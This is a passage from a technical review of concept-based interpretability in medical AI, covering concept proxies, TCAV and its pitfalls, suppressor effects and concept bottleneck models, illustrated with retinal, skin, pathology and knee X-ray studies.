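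Milder versions of this circularity are more common. The researcher may be quicker to see red dots in photographs that she knows produced a high value. Freiesleben warns of a strong confirmation bias towards finding human concepts, especially in the strange synthetic images that some methods generate. Holmberg, Davidsson and Linde (2022), in *Mapping Knowledge Representations to Concepts*, rely on experts to notice when a proposed concept is mixed up with something else. They also observe that a central aim of the medical studies they reviewed was to create trust by finding agreement between the network's variables and clinicians' concepts. Experts who hope for such agreement may be less likely to notice when it is spurious.

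Medicine defines a microaneurysm as a bulge in the wall of a capillary, independently of what any network computes, so specialists can mark microaneurysms without seeing the activations. But the specialists and the network may both mistake a tiny haemorrhage for a microaneurysm, since the two can look alike in a colour photograph. Other evidence, such as a dye that shows the inside of the blood vessels, would help to tell them apart. Boge and Mosig (2025) complain in *Put it to the Test* that networks are usually tested only on existing data. They discuss a network whose apparent "tumour" activations might have tracked bright pixels, so researchers compared the activations with stained tissue.

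### Extension and meaning

Defining a concept independently does not settle what a network would need in order to have it. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, distinguishes a concept's extension from its meaning, or intension, a distinction that goes back to the philosopher Gottlob Frege. The extension is everything that falls under the concept, so the extension of "microaneurysm" is every microaneurysm there is. The intension is what people know when they understand the concept, including how it relates to other concepts. For example, an ophthalmologist knows that a microaneurysm is part of a blood vessel, that diabetes can cause it and that it may leak.

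Räz deliberately chooses an undemanding theory, in which having a concept requires certain abilities but not consciousness. A network shows that it possesses a concept's extension if its activations correctly separate the things that fall under the concept from those that don't. To possess the concept's meaning, it must also represent some of the inferences that connect the concept to others, such as the inference from "cat" to "animal" or "has fur". Training supplies only part of the extension, as labelled examples. The people who label the examples already know the meaning and use it to choose the labels.

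Räz thinks there is some evidence that networks go beyond extensions. In a network trained to classify scenes such as airfields and hangars, researchers found a unit that responded to airplanes, although no label had mentioned them. The network had apparently learned that airplanes are relevant to both kinds of scene. Similarly, a retinopathy network that developed a microaneurysm variable from grades alone would have learned that this lesion is relevant to the disease. This argument depends on having identified the variable correctly, and Räz has two objections to the methods for doing that.

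### Shiny tubes and short lists

The methods Räz examines all identify concepts through examples, and any set of examples fits many concepts. He connects this with what the philosopher W. V. Quine called the indeterminacy of reference. In Quine's illustration, a linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language use the word "gavagai" whenever a rabbit appears. The word could mean "rabbit", but it could also mean "undetached part of a rabbit", and pointing at more rabbits will not show which is meant. In Räz's example, people see a plane where a network may detect a shiny tube with horizontal bars.

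The problem is reduced when researchers choose their own examples, as they do when they compute a concept activation vector from images with and without the concept. For microaneurysms, they can include examples of different sizes and add specks of dust to the images without microaneurysms. But Freiesleben points out that if basketballs are the only orange objects in the collection, the vector may represent orange rather than basketballs. A researcher can rule this out by adding oranges, but she must first recognize that color could be the explanation.

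Other methods compare each variable with a fixed list of concepts and report the best match. Räz objects that the best match may still be a poor one, drawing on the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's argument that the best available explanation may be the best of a bad lot. Suppose the list for a retinal network contains microaneurysms, haemorrhages and two kinds of deposit. A variable that responds to dust on the lens will overlap more with one of these than with the others, probably microaneurysms because they are small, and the method may report it as a microaneurysm detector. Requiring a minimum standard for the match offers some protection, but that standard can be very low. Freiesleben criticises network dissection, a widely used method, for counting a match when the active region and the concept's region overlap by as little as 4% of their combined area.

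Räz proposes two partial remedies. The first is to combine methods, an approach from population biology with the slogan "truth is at the intersection of independent lies". If a vector computed from examples and a synthetic image that strongly activates the variable both suggest that the variable stands for microaneurysms, the conclusion is more credible than if only one does. These methods are less independent than Räz suggests. He considers them independent because the synthetic image is produced by optimisation and the vector is not, but fitting the vector is normally an optimisation too, though a simpler one, and a person has to interpret both results. Räz himself says the combined result can be no better than the set of methods behind it.

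The other remedy is synthetic data with labels for the intermediate concepts as well as the final classes. A programmer could draw artificial retinas and add microaneurysms, haemorrhages and dust independently, so that none of them predicts the others. She would then know what was in each picture and could check whether a method found the right variable. Räz sees the main challenge as devising a principled system for labelling the intermediate concepts. Medicine already has such a system for many lesions, but an artificial microaneurysm contains only what the programmer knew to draw, so a network may respond differently to real ones.

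### A variable that seems to mean "malignant"

An invented case shows how a variable can be falsely linked to a medical concept. A hospital has 1,000 photographs of skin lesions. Pathologists examined tissue from every lesion and found that 200 were malignant. Before taking a photograph, the doctors tend to place a small ruler beside any lesion that worries them. A network trained on these photographs has a variable v that is high when the photograph contains a ruler and low otherwise.

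| | Ruler, v high | No ruler, v low |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant | 180 | 20 |
| Benign | 40 | 760 |

Someone who took a high v to mean "malignant" and a low v to mean "benign" would be right about 940 of the 1,000 lesions. Knowing v removes 0.44 of the 0.72 bits of uncertainty about malignancy. The network may also use v. If its score rises with v, forcing v to be low would reduce the score of 180 malignant lesions, and the network would detect fewer of them.

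The link between v and malignancy disappears once the ruler is taken into account. For benign and malignant lesions alike, v is high in the 220 photographs with a ruler and low in the 780 without one, so within either group it gives no further information about malignancy. If a second hospital, also with 200 malignant lesions in 1,000, put a ruler in every picture, reading a high v as "malignant" would be right for only 20% of its lesions. At a third hospital with the same patients but no rulers, the reading would be right 80% of the time but would miss every malignant lesion.

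The circularity described earlier doesn't arise here, because the pathologists established which lesions were malignant without the network. Researchers can use this independent standard to discover the mistake, but they also need photographs in which the ruler appears without the disease, or the disease without the ruler. Freiesleben cites a similar case outside medicine, in which a classifier distinguished huskies from wolves by the snow in the background.

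Combining methods would probably reveal that v tracks the ruler. A vector computed from the hospital's own malignant examples would agree with v, but a synthetic image that maximised v would presumably show the ruler's markings, and a saliency map would highlight them. If the doctors had instead photographed worrying lesions from closer up, and v tracked the camera's distance, the synthetic image might show a large dark patch with an irregular edge, and the map would highlight the lesion itself. Both would then seem to confirm that v meant "malignant".

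### Concept proxies

The variable v is a concept proxy, an internal variable that functions like a concept on the available data but tracks something else. The term comes from *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* (Boge, 2024), which defines something as a functional concept proxy relative to a set of tasks if it plays the same causal roles in those tasks as a concept plays in human thought, but fails to do so in some task outside the set. Strictly, v does not meet this definition, because it is wrong about 60 lesions even in the first hospital, but it fails as such a proxy would when the task changes.

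Boge argues that current networks develop such proxies and probably not concepts. Researchers studying a network that generates pictures found units that matched trees. Switching off more of these units produced pictures with fewer trees, so the units had the right kind of effect. The researchers also traced faults in the pictures, such as greyish-violet smudges in bedrooms, to other units and improved the pictures by switching those units off. Boge takes the smudges as a sign that the network had learned which patterns of pixels occur together, since a person who knows what a bed is would not connect beds with smudges.

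Another of Boge's arguments concerns images with small, deliberate alterations. In a famous example, noise too faint for people to notice made a network classify a panda as a gibbon. Boge considers the reply that such networks have concepts that are alien to us. He compares the network to a police officer who fails to recognise a fugitive wearing a little make-up. Nobody would explain that failure by saying that the officer had alien concepts. The philosopher Cameron Buckner has argued that the comparison with people may be unfair, partly because a network has to choose from a fixed set of labels and cannot qualify its answer. In some experiments, people could also predict which wrong label a network would choose. Boge answers that these experiments covered only a selection of altered images, for which the network's responses were still fairly close to human ones.

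Proxies that rely on features that do not generalise, such as the ruler variable, are a familiar problem. Researchers call this the Clever Hans problem, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to subtle cues from his trainer. Boge adds the opposite, the "Actually Smart Hans" problem, in which a network succeeds because it uses a feature that does generalise but for which people have no concept. For example, a skin network might detect a tissue pattern that reliably indicates malignancy everywhere but that no dermatologist has described.

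This possibility makes the bad-lot objection more serious, because the right concept would be missing from every list. Boge discusses a network that learned to predict the motion of a damped pendulum through three internal variables. One matched the damping constant, another the spring constant, and the third was almost unused. The researchers could recognise the first two because physicists already knew which constants to compare them with. If a network learned to detect an unknown sign of cancer, comparing its variables with known signs would produce either no match or a misleading match with the nearest familiar sign. A network that outputs only a diagnosis gives no description of the sign that could correct the mistake.

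### People learn from examples too

A defender of concept links can point out that doctors also learn from examples. A trainee dermatologist sees hundreds of lesions that her teachers have labelled, and these labelled examples are consistent with many concepts besides "malignant". Quine's argument was originally about human speakers. If indeterminacy meant that no variable in a network could stand for malignancy, it would seem also to mean that no dermatologist had the concept of malignancy.

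The reply succeeds against the view that learning from examples can never be enough, but it does not support any particular link, because the trainee has more than labelled photographs. She knows that malignancy is a property of cells, that a pathologist can check for it and that a ruler cannot cause it. If a colleague tells her that she has been paying attention to the rulers, she can stop immediately. This ability to revise a concept and connect it with others is central to Boge's account. He cites tests on a parrot called Alex, who could say whether unfamiliar objects had the same colour or the same shape. This is evidence that Alex had separate concepts of colour and shape, which he could recombine, and was not just responding to certain stimuli.

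In Räz's terms, knowing what a concept means helps the trainee apply it correctly to cases unlike those she has seen. A network that learned only from photographs and grades has less information to guide it, so its variables are reliable only to the extent that the training data separated the concept from features that usually occur with it. There is evidence that networks do learn features that are useful more widely. Freiesleben points to the common practice of reusing parts of a trained network for a different task, which would not work if the network had learned only patterns peculiar to its first data set.

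An ophthalmologist could rely on a microaneurysm variable for screening if it tracked microaneurysms in every patient and with every camera at her clinic, even if it lacked some of the connections that the concept has in her own mind. It could still be a proxy in Boge's sense and fail on images that someone had altered to cause errors. But tracking microaneurysms would not be enough if she wanted to use the variable to study how they form or why they leak, because then the connections themselves would matter.

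## Finding medical concepts in a trained network

An ophthalmologist can check how well a variable tracks microaneurysms at her clinic only after someone has found the variable. One group of methods searches a trained network, without changing its weights, for a concept the researcher has named beforehand.

### Single units and probes

Network dissection, which David Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, compares single units with regions that people have outlined in a set of images. A program marks the area where a unit's activation exceeds a high threshold, then divides the overlap between the marked and outlined regions by the total area they cover. If a unit is active over 200 pixels, the outlined haemorrhages cover 50 and the two share 10, the overlap is 10/(200 + 50 − 10), or 4.2%. This would count as a match under the 4% overlap threshold that Freiesleben criticises, although the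 unit misses four fifths of the haemorrhage area.

Outlining concepts in medical images takes a lot of specialists' time, and a concept may be spread over many units. A probe avoids both problems because it needs only a yes-or-no label for each image and can combine all the activations in a layer. The probe's accuracy does not show whether the network uses the concept. However, its weights define a direction in the layer's activation space, and researchers can test whether shifting the activations in that direction changes the network's output.

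### Testing with concept activation vectors

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, turned this idea into a procedure called testing with concept activation vectors, or TCAV. To find out whether a retinopathy network's score for the grade "mild" depends on microaneurysms, a researcher would proceed as follows:

1. Collect photographs that show microaneurysms and a set of counterexamples.
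2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations in one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations.
4. Take the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the microaneurysm side, and scale it to length 1. This is the concept activation vector v.
5. For every photograph of a mild case, compute the gradient of the "mild" score with respect to the layer's activations, and take its dot product with v.
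6. Report the share of these photographs for which the dot product is positive.

In symbols, let f(x) be the layer's activations for photograph x, and let h be the rest of the network, from that layer to the score. The sensitivity to the concept is

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

This is the rate at which the score would change if the activations moved slightly in the direction v. Suppose a layer has only two units, v is (0.6, 0.8), and there are five photographs:

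| Photograph | Gradient | Dot product with v |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.6 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0.8 |
| 3 | (−1, 0.5) | −0.2 |
| 4 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.7 |
| 5 | (2, −1) | 0.4 |

Four of the five dot products are positive, so the TCAV score is 4/5, or 0.8. The score depends only on the signs of the dot products, not their size. If the gradient for photograph 3 were ten times as large, its dot product would be −2 and the average over the five photographs would fall from 0.46 to 0.1, but the TCAV score would still be 0.8.

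Any two sets of images produce a vector, even if the images have nothing to do with a concept. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with new random counterexamples, typically 500 times, and use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. Other researchers also compute vectors from randomly labelled images and compare the scores. Passing the t-test shows that the influence has a consistent sign, but it may still be weak. With 500 runs and a standard deviation of 0.1, even an average score of 0.52 would pass easily.

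Kim and colleagues tested TCAV on networks for which they could estimate the right answer. They wrote captions into photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and trained four networks, each with a different share of wrong captions. Testing the networks on photographs without captions showed how much each one relied on the picture. The TCAV scores closely matched these results. Fifty people also looked at saliency maps for two of the networks and judged whether the picture or the caption was more important. They were right only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They did not see TCAV scores, so the experiment does not show whether people would have understood those better.

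### Agreement with medical textbooks

Kim and colleagues also applied TCAV to a network that sorts retinal photographs into the five grades of retinopathy. For proliferative disease, the scores were high for findings that doctors associate with that grade and low for an irrelevant one. For mild disease, the score was high for microaneurysms, as expected, but also fairly high for a kind of aneurysm more typical of moderate disease. The network often graded mild cases as moderate. A doctor who reviewed the results said she would like to tell the model to give the second kind of aneurysm less importance for the mild grade.

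This is a useful lead, but it does not yet explain the errors. The high score means that the aneurysms tend to raise the network's score for "mild". To explain why the network graded mild cases as moderate, the researchers would also have to show that the aneurysms raise the score for "moderate" by more in the same photographs.

Lucieri, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *On Interpretability of Deep Learning based Skin Lesion Classifiers*, tested signs that dermatologists use to distinguish melanomas from naevi (ordinary moles). Their network had learned from 9,640 images. They computed the vectors from 823 other images that experts had labelled for each sign. For each sign, they trained 20 vectors on different samples and compared them with 50 vectors from randomly labelled images. The results agreed well with dermatology textbooks. Irregular streaks and a blue-whitish veil raised the score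 for melanoma and lowered the one for naevus, while regular streaks did the reverse. A second dataset of 200 images gave weaker results. Only 36 of its images showed a veil, and many of the classifiers trained on it were barely more accurate than those trained on random labels.

Lucieri and colleagues conclude that the network uses disease-related concepts correctly. But signs of melanoma occur mostly in melanomas, so a classifier that separates images with a veil from images without one may largely be separating melanomas from moles. The melanoma score would then rise along the "veil" vector even if the network had no variable for veils. Most of the melanoma signs also raised the score for seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth, which suggests that several of the vectors may partly mean "not a mole". Lucieri and colleagues instead attribute this rise to the growths themselves, in which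 dermatologists have also reported dots and blue-grey areas. Computing the veil vector from melanomas alone, half of them with a veil, would help to decide between these explanations.

### Measurements and patient histories

Many medical findings are matters of degree. Pathologists who grade breast cancer, for instance, consider how large and irregular the cell nuclei are. Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller (2018), in *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology*, replace the classifier in TCAV with a linear regression that predicts a measurement from the activations. The resulting regression concept vector points in the direction in which the measurement increases fastest. They also replace the share of positive values with a score that takes size and consistency into account:

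Br = R² × (mean of S / standard deviation of S)

R² is the share of the variation in the measurement that the regression captures. If R² is 0.5, the mean sensitivity 0.2 and the standard deviation 0.1, Br is 1. If the sensitivities are more spread out, with a standard deviation of 0.4, Br is 0.25. The researchers then divide all the scores by the largest absolute value, so that they lie between −1 and 1.

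Their network classified small patches of lymph node tissue as tumour or non-tumour with 92.4% accuracy. They used 300 patches of breast tissue, in which people had outlined the nuclei, to compute vectors for six measurements of the nuclei. Contrast, a measurement of texture, made "tumour" more likely, with a TCAV score of 0.75 and a Br of 0.25. Correlation, another measurement of texture, made it less likely, with scores of 0.1 and −1. The −1 means only that this was the strongest of the six effects. For the Euler coefficient, a measurement of shape, the regression was so unstable that the vector was probably random. TCAV still gave a borderline significant result for it (p = 0.01), while Br was close to zero.

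Graziani and colleagues interpret the contrast result as consistent with the standard grading system, in which unusually dark nuclei are a warning sign. The agreement is loose, because contrast here measures how much neighbouring pixels differ, and a dark nucleus can be uniform.

Health records add the problem of time. Mincu, Baur and colleagues (2020), in *Concept-based model explanations for Electronic Health Records*, trained a network on intensive care records to predict acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. The records covered 47,296 patients and 70,770 kinds of entry, such as laboratory values and prescriptions. The researchers defined each concept by a stretch of a patient's stay, usually the 24 hours before the injury. They chose comparison patients of similar age and length of stay, among other things. They tested four concepts:

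| Concept | Why they chose it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney injury | Almost the same as the outcome, so the method should find it | Raised the predicted risk throughout |
| Anti-inflammatory painkillers | Can damage the kidneys | Small and less clear effect |
| Antibiotics | Stand-in for sepsis, which can damage the kidneys | Influenced the predictions; the classifier was 61% to 65% accurate, depending on the layer |
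| Sex | Not among the network's inputs | Classifier no better than chance |

The antibiotics classifier misclassified more than a third of cases, so its vector represents the concept only roughly. Doctors also prescribe antibiotics to patients who don't have sepsis. Mincu and colleagues point out that failing to find a vector for sex does not show that the network doesn't use the concept. The patients may have been too varied, or the 24 hours may have been the wrong period. They also warn that a researcher could keep adjusting the examples until she finds the concept she hopes for.

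Their sensitivities can also mislead because they use the gradient of the predicted probability, which hardly changes when it is close to 0 or 1. A concept can therefore seem irrelevant when the network is most certain, even if it contributed a great deal to that certainty.

### Searching for shortcuts

Researchers who test only the concepts they expect to matter are unlikely to discover that a network relies on something else. The main obstacle to testing more concepts is the need for labelled examples. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, a 2026 review, describes concept methods as requiring annotation work in exchange for explanations that clinicians can check.

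In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, Janizek, Lateef and colleagues (2026) used a second model to supply the labels. They examined models that accept both images and text, and tested the 20,000 most common English words plus a list of dermatological terms. The second model, trained to match images with captions, rated how well each word fitted each image. The researchers used regression on these ratings to obtain a vector for each word, then ranked the words by their average sensitivity.

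The first test used simple drawings in which the researchers could control which features the model learned to use. For six of eight pairs of features, such as square or circle, the sensitivities correlated well with the effect of changing the feature. The method failed for the other two pairs, which concerned position (left or right, top or bottom). In a harder test, a feature was evidence against a label in the training images but tended to occur with that label in the images used for the analysis. The method identified the direction of the feature's effect correctly in 92% of cases. A method that only correlated the ratings with the model's output did so in 18%, which is good evidence that the gradients provide information that correlations miss.

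In photographs of skin lesions, "tattoo" and the terms for small bleeds under the skin were among the words that made "malignant" more likely. The images that scored highest on these vectors showed blue or purple ink, not tattoos or bleeds. Dermatologists often use such ink to mark a lesion for biopsy, so it is a real counterpart to the invented ruler in the previous section. The researchers confirmed the ink's effect by adding marks to computer-generated pictures of skin. The marks raised the probability of "malignant" for darker skin whether or not the prompt included example cases, but for lighter skin only when it did not. In chest radiographs, a vector named "wiring" responded to pacemaker wires and other devices that suggest a patient is already ill.

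The method found dependencies that nobody had listed in advance, but it often mislabeled them, so the researchers had to look at images to work out what each vector tracked. It also needs access to gradients, so Janizek and colleagues could not apply it directly to commercial models. They used versions of OpenFlamingo, a much smaller open model.

Researchers can also see what a vector tracks by generating images that vary along it. *Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors*, a preliminary study from 2025, uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs the image from it. The researchers find a vector for a concept such as an enlarged heart in the codes of chest radiographs, move a patient's code along it and compare the new image with the old one. The images show what changes along the vector in the autoencoder, but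 a separate diagnostic network may use different features.

### Dependence on examples, layers and positions

The choice of counterexamples can change what a vector means. If a researcher compares retinal photographs showing microaneurysms with random holiday pictures, the classifier can succeed just by recognising retinas. Photographs of retinas without microaneurysms, taken with the same cameras, would be a better comparison. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) show in *Concept activation vectors* that vectors can depend strongly on the counterexamples, a choice they describe as rather arbitrary and largely overlooked. Kim and colleagues propose relative vectors, which separate one concept from a related one, such as microaneurysms from haemorrhages.

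Chance plays a part too. More examples make the vector itself more stable, but they may not make the TCAV score more stable, as Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) explain in *α-TCAV*. Suppose that the estimated sensitivity for one photograph varies around a true value μ with variance σ²/N, where N is the number of examples. If the variation follows a normal distribution, the probability that the estimate is positive is

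P(S > 0) = Φ(√N · μ / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a concept with no influence, μ is 0 and this probability is one half, however large N is. The estimate gets closer and closer to zero, but its sign remains a coin flip.

Schnoor and colleagues suggest replacing the all-or-nothing count with Φ(√N · S / σ), which they interpret as the probability that the concept's true influence is positive. With S = 0.1, σ = 2 and N = 100, the photograph counts as 0.69 instead of 1. With 400 examples and the same S, it would count as 0.84. For a concept without influence, the new value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so its variance is 1/12 instead of 1/4, but still doesn't shrink with more data. They also recommend computing one vector from all the available examples instead of averaging over several smaller batches. They tested the approach on photographs of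 birds, so its value for medical images has yet to be shown.

Results can also differ between layers. In the networks that Kim and colleagues studied, classifiers could recognise colours from any layer but recognised objects better from later ones. Graziani and colleagues found most of their measurements of nuclei in early layers. Nicolson (2024) shows in *Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging*, an Oxford thesis, that vectors for the same concept in two layers generally don't have the same effect on the network. For example, if the next layer replaces negative values with zero, adding 1 to an activation of 2 raises the result from 2 to 3, while adding 1 to an activation of −3 changes nothing. No single addition in the next layer has both effects. Nicolson therefore recommends computing vectors in several layers, which also makes it harder to report only the layer with the most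 favourable result.

Position is a less obvious source of error. In a convolutional layer, TCAV treats each channel at each position as a separate number. The last convolutional layer of the chest classifier described earlier would give 102,400 numbers (10 × 10 × 1,024). If most of the example images show a finding on the left, the vector will represent it there. Nicolson detects this by calculating the length of the part of the vector for each position and displaying the lengths as a map.

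### Overlapping concepts and concepts without a direction

Findings that often occur together tend to have similar vectors. Nicolson demonstrated this with artificial images of coloured shapes, where the vectors for "red" and "triangle" were more similar the more often triangles were red. Such overlap is normal in medicine because diseases produce several signs at once.

The two-unit example shows how overlap can mislead. Suppose the vector for haemorrhages is (1, 0) and the vector for microaneurysms is (0.6, 0.8). If the network's grade depends only on the first unit, its gradient is (1, 0) for every photograph. The dot product with the microaneurysm vector is then always 0.6, so microaneurysms get the maximum TCAV score of 1, even though the network uses only the haemorrhage direction. Nicolson advises comparing the vectors of related concepts and checking whether their similarity matches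 what is known about the concepts. From a similarity of 0.6, a researcher could tell that the two scores are not separate pieces of evidence, but not which of the two findings the network uses.

Some concepts may not correspond to any direction. Suppose a unit measures the brightness of a photograph and the concept is "badly exposed". Very low and very high values both count as badly exposed, so a linear classifier using only this unit cannot separate bad exposures from good ones. Concept activation regions address this by allowing a curved boundary. *In-hoc Concept Representations to Regularise Deep Learning in Medical Imaging*, a 2025 paper, includes them among four ways of representing medical concepts. However, the direction that leads further into the region can differ from image to image, so a single vector cannot represent the concept.

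In *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026) object to searching a network's inner layers for concepts, because single units often respond to several unrelated things and the layers of differently built networks are not comparable. They instead describe the input as a sum of patterns from a fixed dictionary, plus a remainder, and calculate how much each pattern contributes to the output. For a heart trace, the patterns can be waves of known length and shape. Two networks can be compared directly because the same dictionary is used for both. The method seems less suited to microaneurysms, because the dictionary entry for a small dark dot would describe a speck of dust just as well.

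### Classifier weights that respond to noise

Even if the examples are well chosen and the concept has a direction, the classifier's weights may not point along it. One cause is what Haufe and colleagues call a suppressor, a variable that helps a model only by cancelling a disturbance in another variable. They used an example with such a variable to argue against gradient maps.

Their example concerned a model's inputs, but the same thing can happen inside a network. Suppose that a layer has two units with activations

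a₁ = m + d and a₂ = d

where m is 1 if the eye has microaneurysms and 0 otherwise, and d is a disturbance, such as uneven lighting, that is unrelated to them. The difference a₁ − a₂ equals m, so the classifier's vector is about (0.71, −0.71). The second unit has a large weight in it, although its activation carries no information about microaneurysms.

Using this vector can make the TCAV score too high or too low. If a network's score is −a₂, it depends only on the lighting, but its gradient is (0, −1), so the dot product is 0.71 for every photograph and the TCAV score for microaneurysms is 1. If the score is a₁ + a₂, a microaneurysm raises it by 1, but the gradient is (1, 1), so the dot product is 0 and the TCAV score is 0.

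The usual fix is to drop the classifier and subtract the average activations of the counterexamples from those of the concept examples. Researchers call the resulting vector a pattern-CAV. In this example it is (1, 0), provided that the lighting is the same on average in both sets. The dot products are then 0 and 1, both correct. A faster variant called FastCAV subtracts the average activations of all the images instead, which changes the vector's length but not its direction. *ConEx*, a 2026 method for drawing saliency maps of concepts, also uses the difference of averages and describes it as more robust to perturbations than vectors from classifiers.

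Haufe and colleagues caution that such repairs assume linear relationships or normally distributed data, and either cannot be applied to nonlinear models or perform poorly on nonlinear data. The difference of averages also includes every other average difference between the two sets. If d were higher by 0.5 on average in the photographs with microaneurysms, the vector would be (1.5, 0.5) and partly represent the lighting. The original classifier would have cancelled this difference, so researchers who switch to averages have to match their examples and counterexamples more carefully.

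## Networks built to diagnose through named concepts

The methods above search for variables that training never required the network to have. A developer can avoid this search by deciding beforehand what some variables will represent. A concept bottleneck model first predicts named concepts, then computes the diagnosis from those predictions alone. Early versions, from around 2009, soon fell behind ordinary deep networks in accuracy. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) gave a simple method for building one from almost any deep network and found that it could match the original network's accuracy.

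### From concept scores to a diagnosis

The developer gives one layer exactly as many units as there are concepts. The part of the network up to that layer, g, turns an image x into concept scores, and the remaining part, f, turns the scores into a diagnosis. Each training image needs a label for every concept as well as one for the diagnosis. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two parts:

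- Independent training fits g to the concept labels. Separately, it fits f to predict the diagnosis from the concept labels that doctors supplied.
- Sequential training fits g in the same way, then fits f to the scores that g produces.
- Joint training fits both parts at once.

For each training image with diagnosis y and concept labels c₁ to cₖ, joint training adds up the errors

E(f(g(x)), y) + λ · [E₁(g₁(x), c₁) + … + Eₖ(gₖ(x), cₖ)]

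and minimises the total over all images. The first term is the error in the diagnosis, and the terms in brackets are the errors in the concepts. The constant λ determines how much the concepts count. With λ close to 0 the result is an ordinary network, and with a very large λ it approaches sequential training.

A clinician can correct a concept score while using the model. Suppose a network grades arthritis of the knee as 0.5 + 1.5n + s, where n is its score for a narrowed joint space and s its score for a bone spur. If n is 0.8 and s is 0.9, the grade is 2.6. A radiologist who sees that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image can set s to 0, and the grade drops to 1.7. Setting a score to 0 also shows what the grade would have been without that finding, which is hard to work out from pixels. Koh and colleagues stress that such a correction changes only the network's value for the concept.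 It does not show what would happen to a patient whose spur disappeared.

### Ten findings in the knee

Koh and colleagues tested the design on 36,369 knee X-rays from 4,172 people who had osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. The network predicted the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, a standard measure of severity, which the researchers shortened to a scale of 0 to 3. The ten concepts covered bone spurs and sclerosis (hardened bone) on the inner and outer sides of both the thigh bone and the shin bone, and narrowing of the joint space on each side of the knee. The researchers dropped eight rarer findings, such as cysts, because there were too few examples to learn from.

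The ordinary network's typical error (root mean square error) was 0.441 grades, compared with 0.418 for bottleneck models trained jointly or sequentially and 0.435 for those trained independently. The bottleneck models also predicted the concepts more accurately, with a typical error of 0.53 standard deviations, compared with 0.68 for probes reading the concepts from the ordinary network. Sequentially trained bottleneck models needed only a quarter of the data to match the ordinary network.

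To simulate corrections, the researchers replaced concept scores with the values that radiologists had recorded. Replacing two scores reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. After all ten replacements, the independently trained model was the most accurate, probably because its second part had learned from recorded values. In a joint model with λ set to 0.01 instead of 1, corrections made the grades slightly worse.

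The benefit may be smaller in a real clinic. Radiologists had looked for most of these findings only in people who reached grade 2 on the original scale in at least one knee at some visit. Koh and colleagues entered zero for everyone else, so correcting one of those people's spur scores to zero gives the model information about the grade it is supposed to predict. The corrections also came from a database, so the experiment did not test how clinicians would use the system.

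### Bottlenecks that need fewer labels

Few hospitals have images with a label for every finding. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, avoid most of the labelling by starting from a finished network. They compute a concept activation vector v for each concept, using a separate collection of images, and define the concept score as

s = (a · v) / (v · v)

where a is the list of the layer's activations for the new image. A simple weighted sum of the scores then gives the diagnosis. For skin lesions they used eight concepts, with 50 pairs of images for each. The weights agreed with medical knowledge, much like the TCAV scores that Lucieri and colleagues obtained for similar signs.

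People can edit such a model for all patients at once. If a vector turned out to track surgical ink, as in the experiments by Janizek and colleagues, a developer could set its weight to zero. But the scores have the same weaknesses as concept activation vectors, so a score for a blue-whitish veil may partly mean "not a mole".

Scores can also come from a model trained to match images with text, such as MONET ("medical concept retriever") in dermatology. The University of Washington's *MONET helps paint a clearer picture of medical AI systems* (2024) describes it as a tool for annotating images and checking other systems. *Synthesized clinical notes enable training robust multimodal AI models* reports that MONET was trained on 105,550 image-text pairs from PubMed and textbooks. MONET turns an image and a phrase such as "blue-whitish veil" into two vectors and uses their similarity as the concept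 score, so nobody has to label images for each new concept.

MONET's developers used it to examine more than 70,000 skin images from several sources. They report in a Springer Nature Communities post, *Toward trustworthy medical AI via leveraging foundation models*, that the correlation between concepts and malignancy differed by source. So in any bottleneck model, weights that suit one hospital's patients may be wrong for another's, even if the concept scores are correct.

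In *A two-step concept-based approach for enhanced interpretability and trust*, Patrício, Teixeira and Neves (2025) also replace the second half of the bottleneck, using a large language model. An image-text model scores the concepts, a threshold turns each score into yes or no, and the language model uses the resulting description to classify the image as melanoma or naevus. A clinician can correct a finding by editing the description.

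### Accuracy beside unrestricted networks

If the listed concepts are not enough for the diagnosis, a developer can add a side channel, a second path from the image to the output that bypasses the concepts. Yuksekgonul and colleagues keep their concept-based predictor fixed and fit a second predictor that uses the original activations to correct the first one's errors. The table compares all three designs. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen malignant lesion scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one.

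| Task | Study | Unrestricted network | Concepts only | Concepts and side channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee grade (typical error, lower is better) | Koh and colleagues | 0.441 | 0.418 joint, 0.435 independent | Not tested |
| 200 bird species (share wrong, lower is better) | Koh and colleagues | 17.5% | 19.9% joint, 24.0% independent | Not tested |
| Skin lesions, HAM10000 collection (AUROC, higher is better) | Yuksekgonul and colleagues | 0.963 | 0.947 | 0.962 |
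| Skin lesions, ISIC collection (AUROC, higher is better) | Yuksekgonul and colleagues | 0.821 | 0.736 | 0.801 |

Yuksekgonul and colleagues say that their bottleneck matches the original network on both skin collections. That is a fair description of the first collection, but on the second the bottleneck loses about a quarter of the original's advantage over chance (0.5).

The knee was a favourable case because radiologists use these findings to assign the grade. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) gave a predictor all ten recorded findings and got an error of only 0.16. The findings contained nearly all the information needed for the grade, and most of the bottleneck's error came from misreading the X-rays. Eight visible signs are a less complete basis for determining whether a skin lesion is malignant.

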